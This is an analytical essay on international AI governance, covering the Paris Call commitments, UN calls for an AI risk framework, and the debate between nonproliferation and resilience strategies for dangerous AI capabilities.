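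The signatories promise to work on common methods for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive test results, and share warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to have a way to shut models down, including during training and internal use. This is one of the few international commitments that cover AI inside laboratories.

The promise to shut models down applies only to operations within a developer's control, so it can't cover weights that other people have downloaded. Developers acknowledge that users can remove a model's safeguards, but commit only to recognising the importance of the problem.

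The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris Call, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), though US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. The text sets no shared limits on risk, and developers support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". A government could have signed without giving up much, so the difficulty of verifying compliance is a poor explanation for staying out. The Trump administration had also declined to sign the even less specific statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

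Prestige may matter too. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI on September 21, and France did not sign. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration.

On November 23, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to the task he proposed, asking them to agree within that time on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls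 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Many countries also want more access to AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of chips for poorer countries. It would therefore be hard to persuade these countries to join a treaty that only restricted chips. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dealt with a similar demand by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology. That bargain would be harder to copy for AI, which has no equivalent of the plants that nuclear inspectors watch.

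### Nonproliferation or resilience

These cases bear on the main policy dispute, which is whether governments should try to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading or prepare for them to spread. Hendrycks and colleagues argue for trying to stop the spread. They think great powers can deter each other, partly by threatening to sabotage any project that seeks dominance. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit what terrorists can do. Besides controlling chips, Hendrycks and colleagues would protect model weights from theft and have AI companies detect and block malicious users.

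The nuclear precedent lends this position some support. Controls on materials helped keep nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands, even though the controls were imperfect. If a single release of a pathogen could kill millions, even a modest reduction in the number of people able to make one would be valuable.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience. They think AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, since the methods for building AI are widely known. As training gets cheaper, governments would have to keep extending their controls, from chips to open-weight models and eventually to ordinary customers' access. If control failed anyway, because of a single leak or a cheaper training method, a society that had relied on control would be unprepared.

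They also argue that nonproliferation can create new dangers. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a flaw in one model will affect every product built on it. In the 2000s, worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Restrictions would also let fewer outside researchers study the models closely.

In the newer essay, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A presidential order banning the release of open-weight models would do all three. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out such measures, but they want stronger reasons for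 them.

Kapoor and Narayanan take their historical examples mainly from computing. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later abandoned most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Anyone could download many of these tools, but defenders often benefited more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet went through a bad period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

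These precedents are much weaker for biology, because nobody can undo a pandemic the way a company can repair software after an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore put defences at the later steps of a biological attack, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. This could work well against an attacker who has to buy what they need, but it offers little protection if someone gets past those checks and vaccines take months to arrive.

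The dispute over policy doesn't depend on whether AI is a normal technology. In an essay arguing that it isn't, oliviahelens writes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be correct, because defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Restriction as a way to buy time

A middle position is to restrict a capability briefly while defenders prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, writing that testing models before release could give defenders more time if done well, and that limiting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But they expect the delay to last only months, so its value depends on how much defenders get done in that time.

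Under Project Glasswing, maintainers made 629 fixes in about seven months, or about 90 a month. At that rate, a five-month delay would let them fix about 450 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, or 9 per cent. A ten-month delay would raise this to 18 per cent. Working four times as fast would raise it to 35 per cent in five months.

The rate probably wasn't constant, and many of the flaws were minor. Defenders may also have fixed the most dangerous ones first, which would make the delay more useful than it looks from the percentages. Even so, paying more people to fix flaws would have achieved more than a longer restriction, and governments could have done it without a treaty or control over AI companies.

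Delay should help more where only a few organisations have to act. Relatively few companies sell custom DNA, and they could adopt stricter checks much faster than millions of computer owners could install an update. Both sides of the dispute favour this screening, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Governments have done little to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this to how American government works. Resilience requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. It is also easier to justify imposing burdens on the companies that create a risk than on everyone who has to prepare for it.
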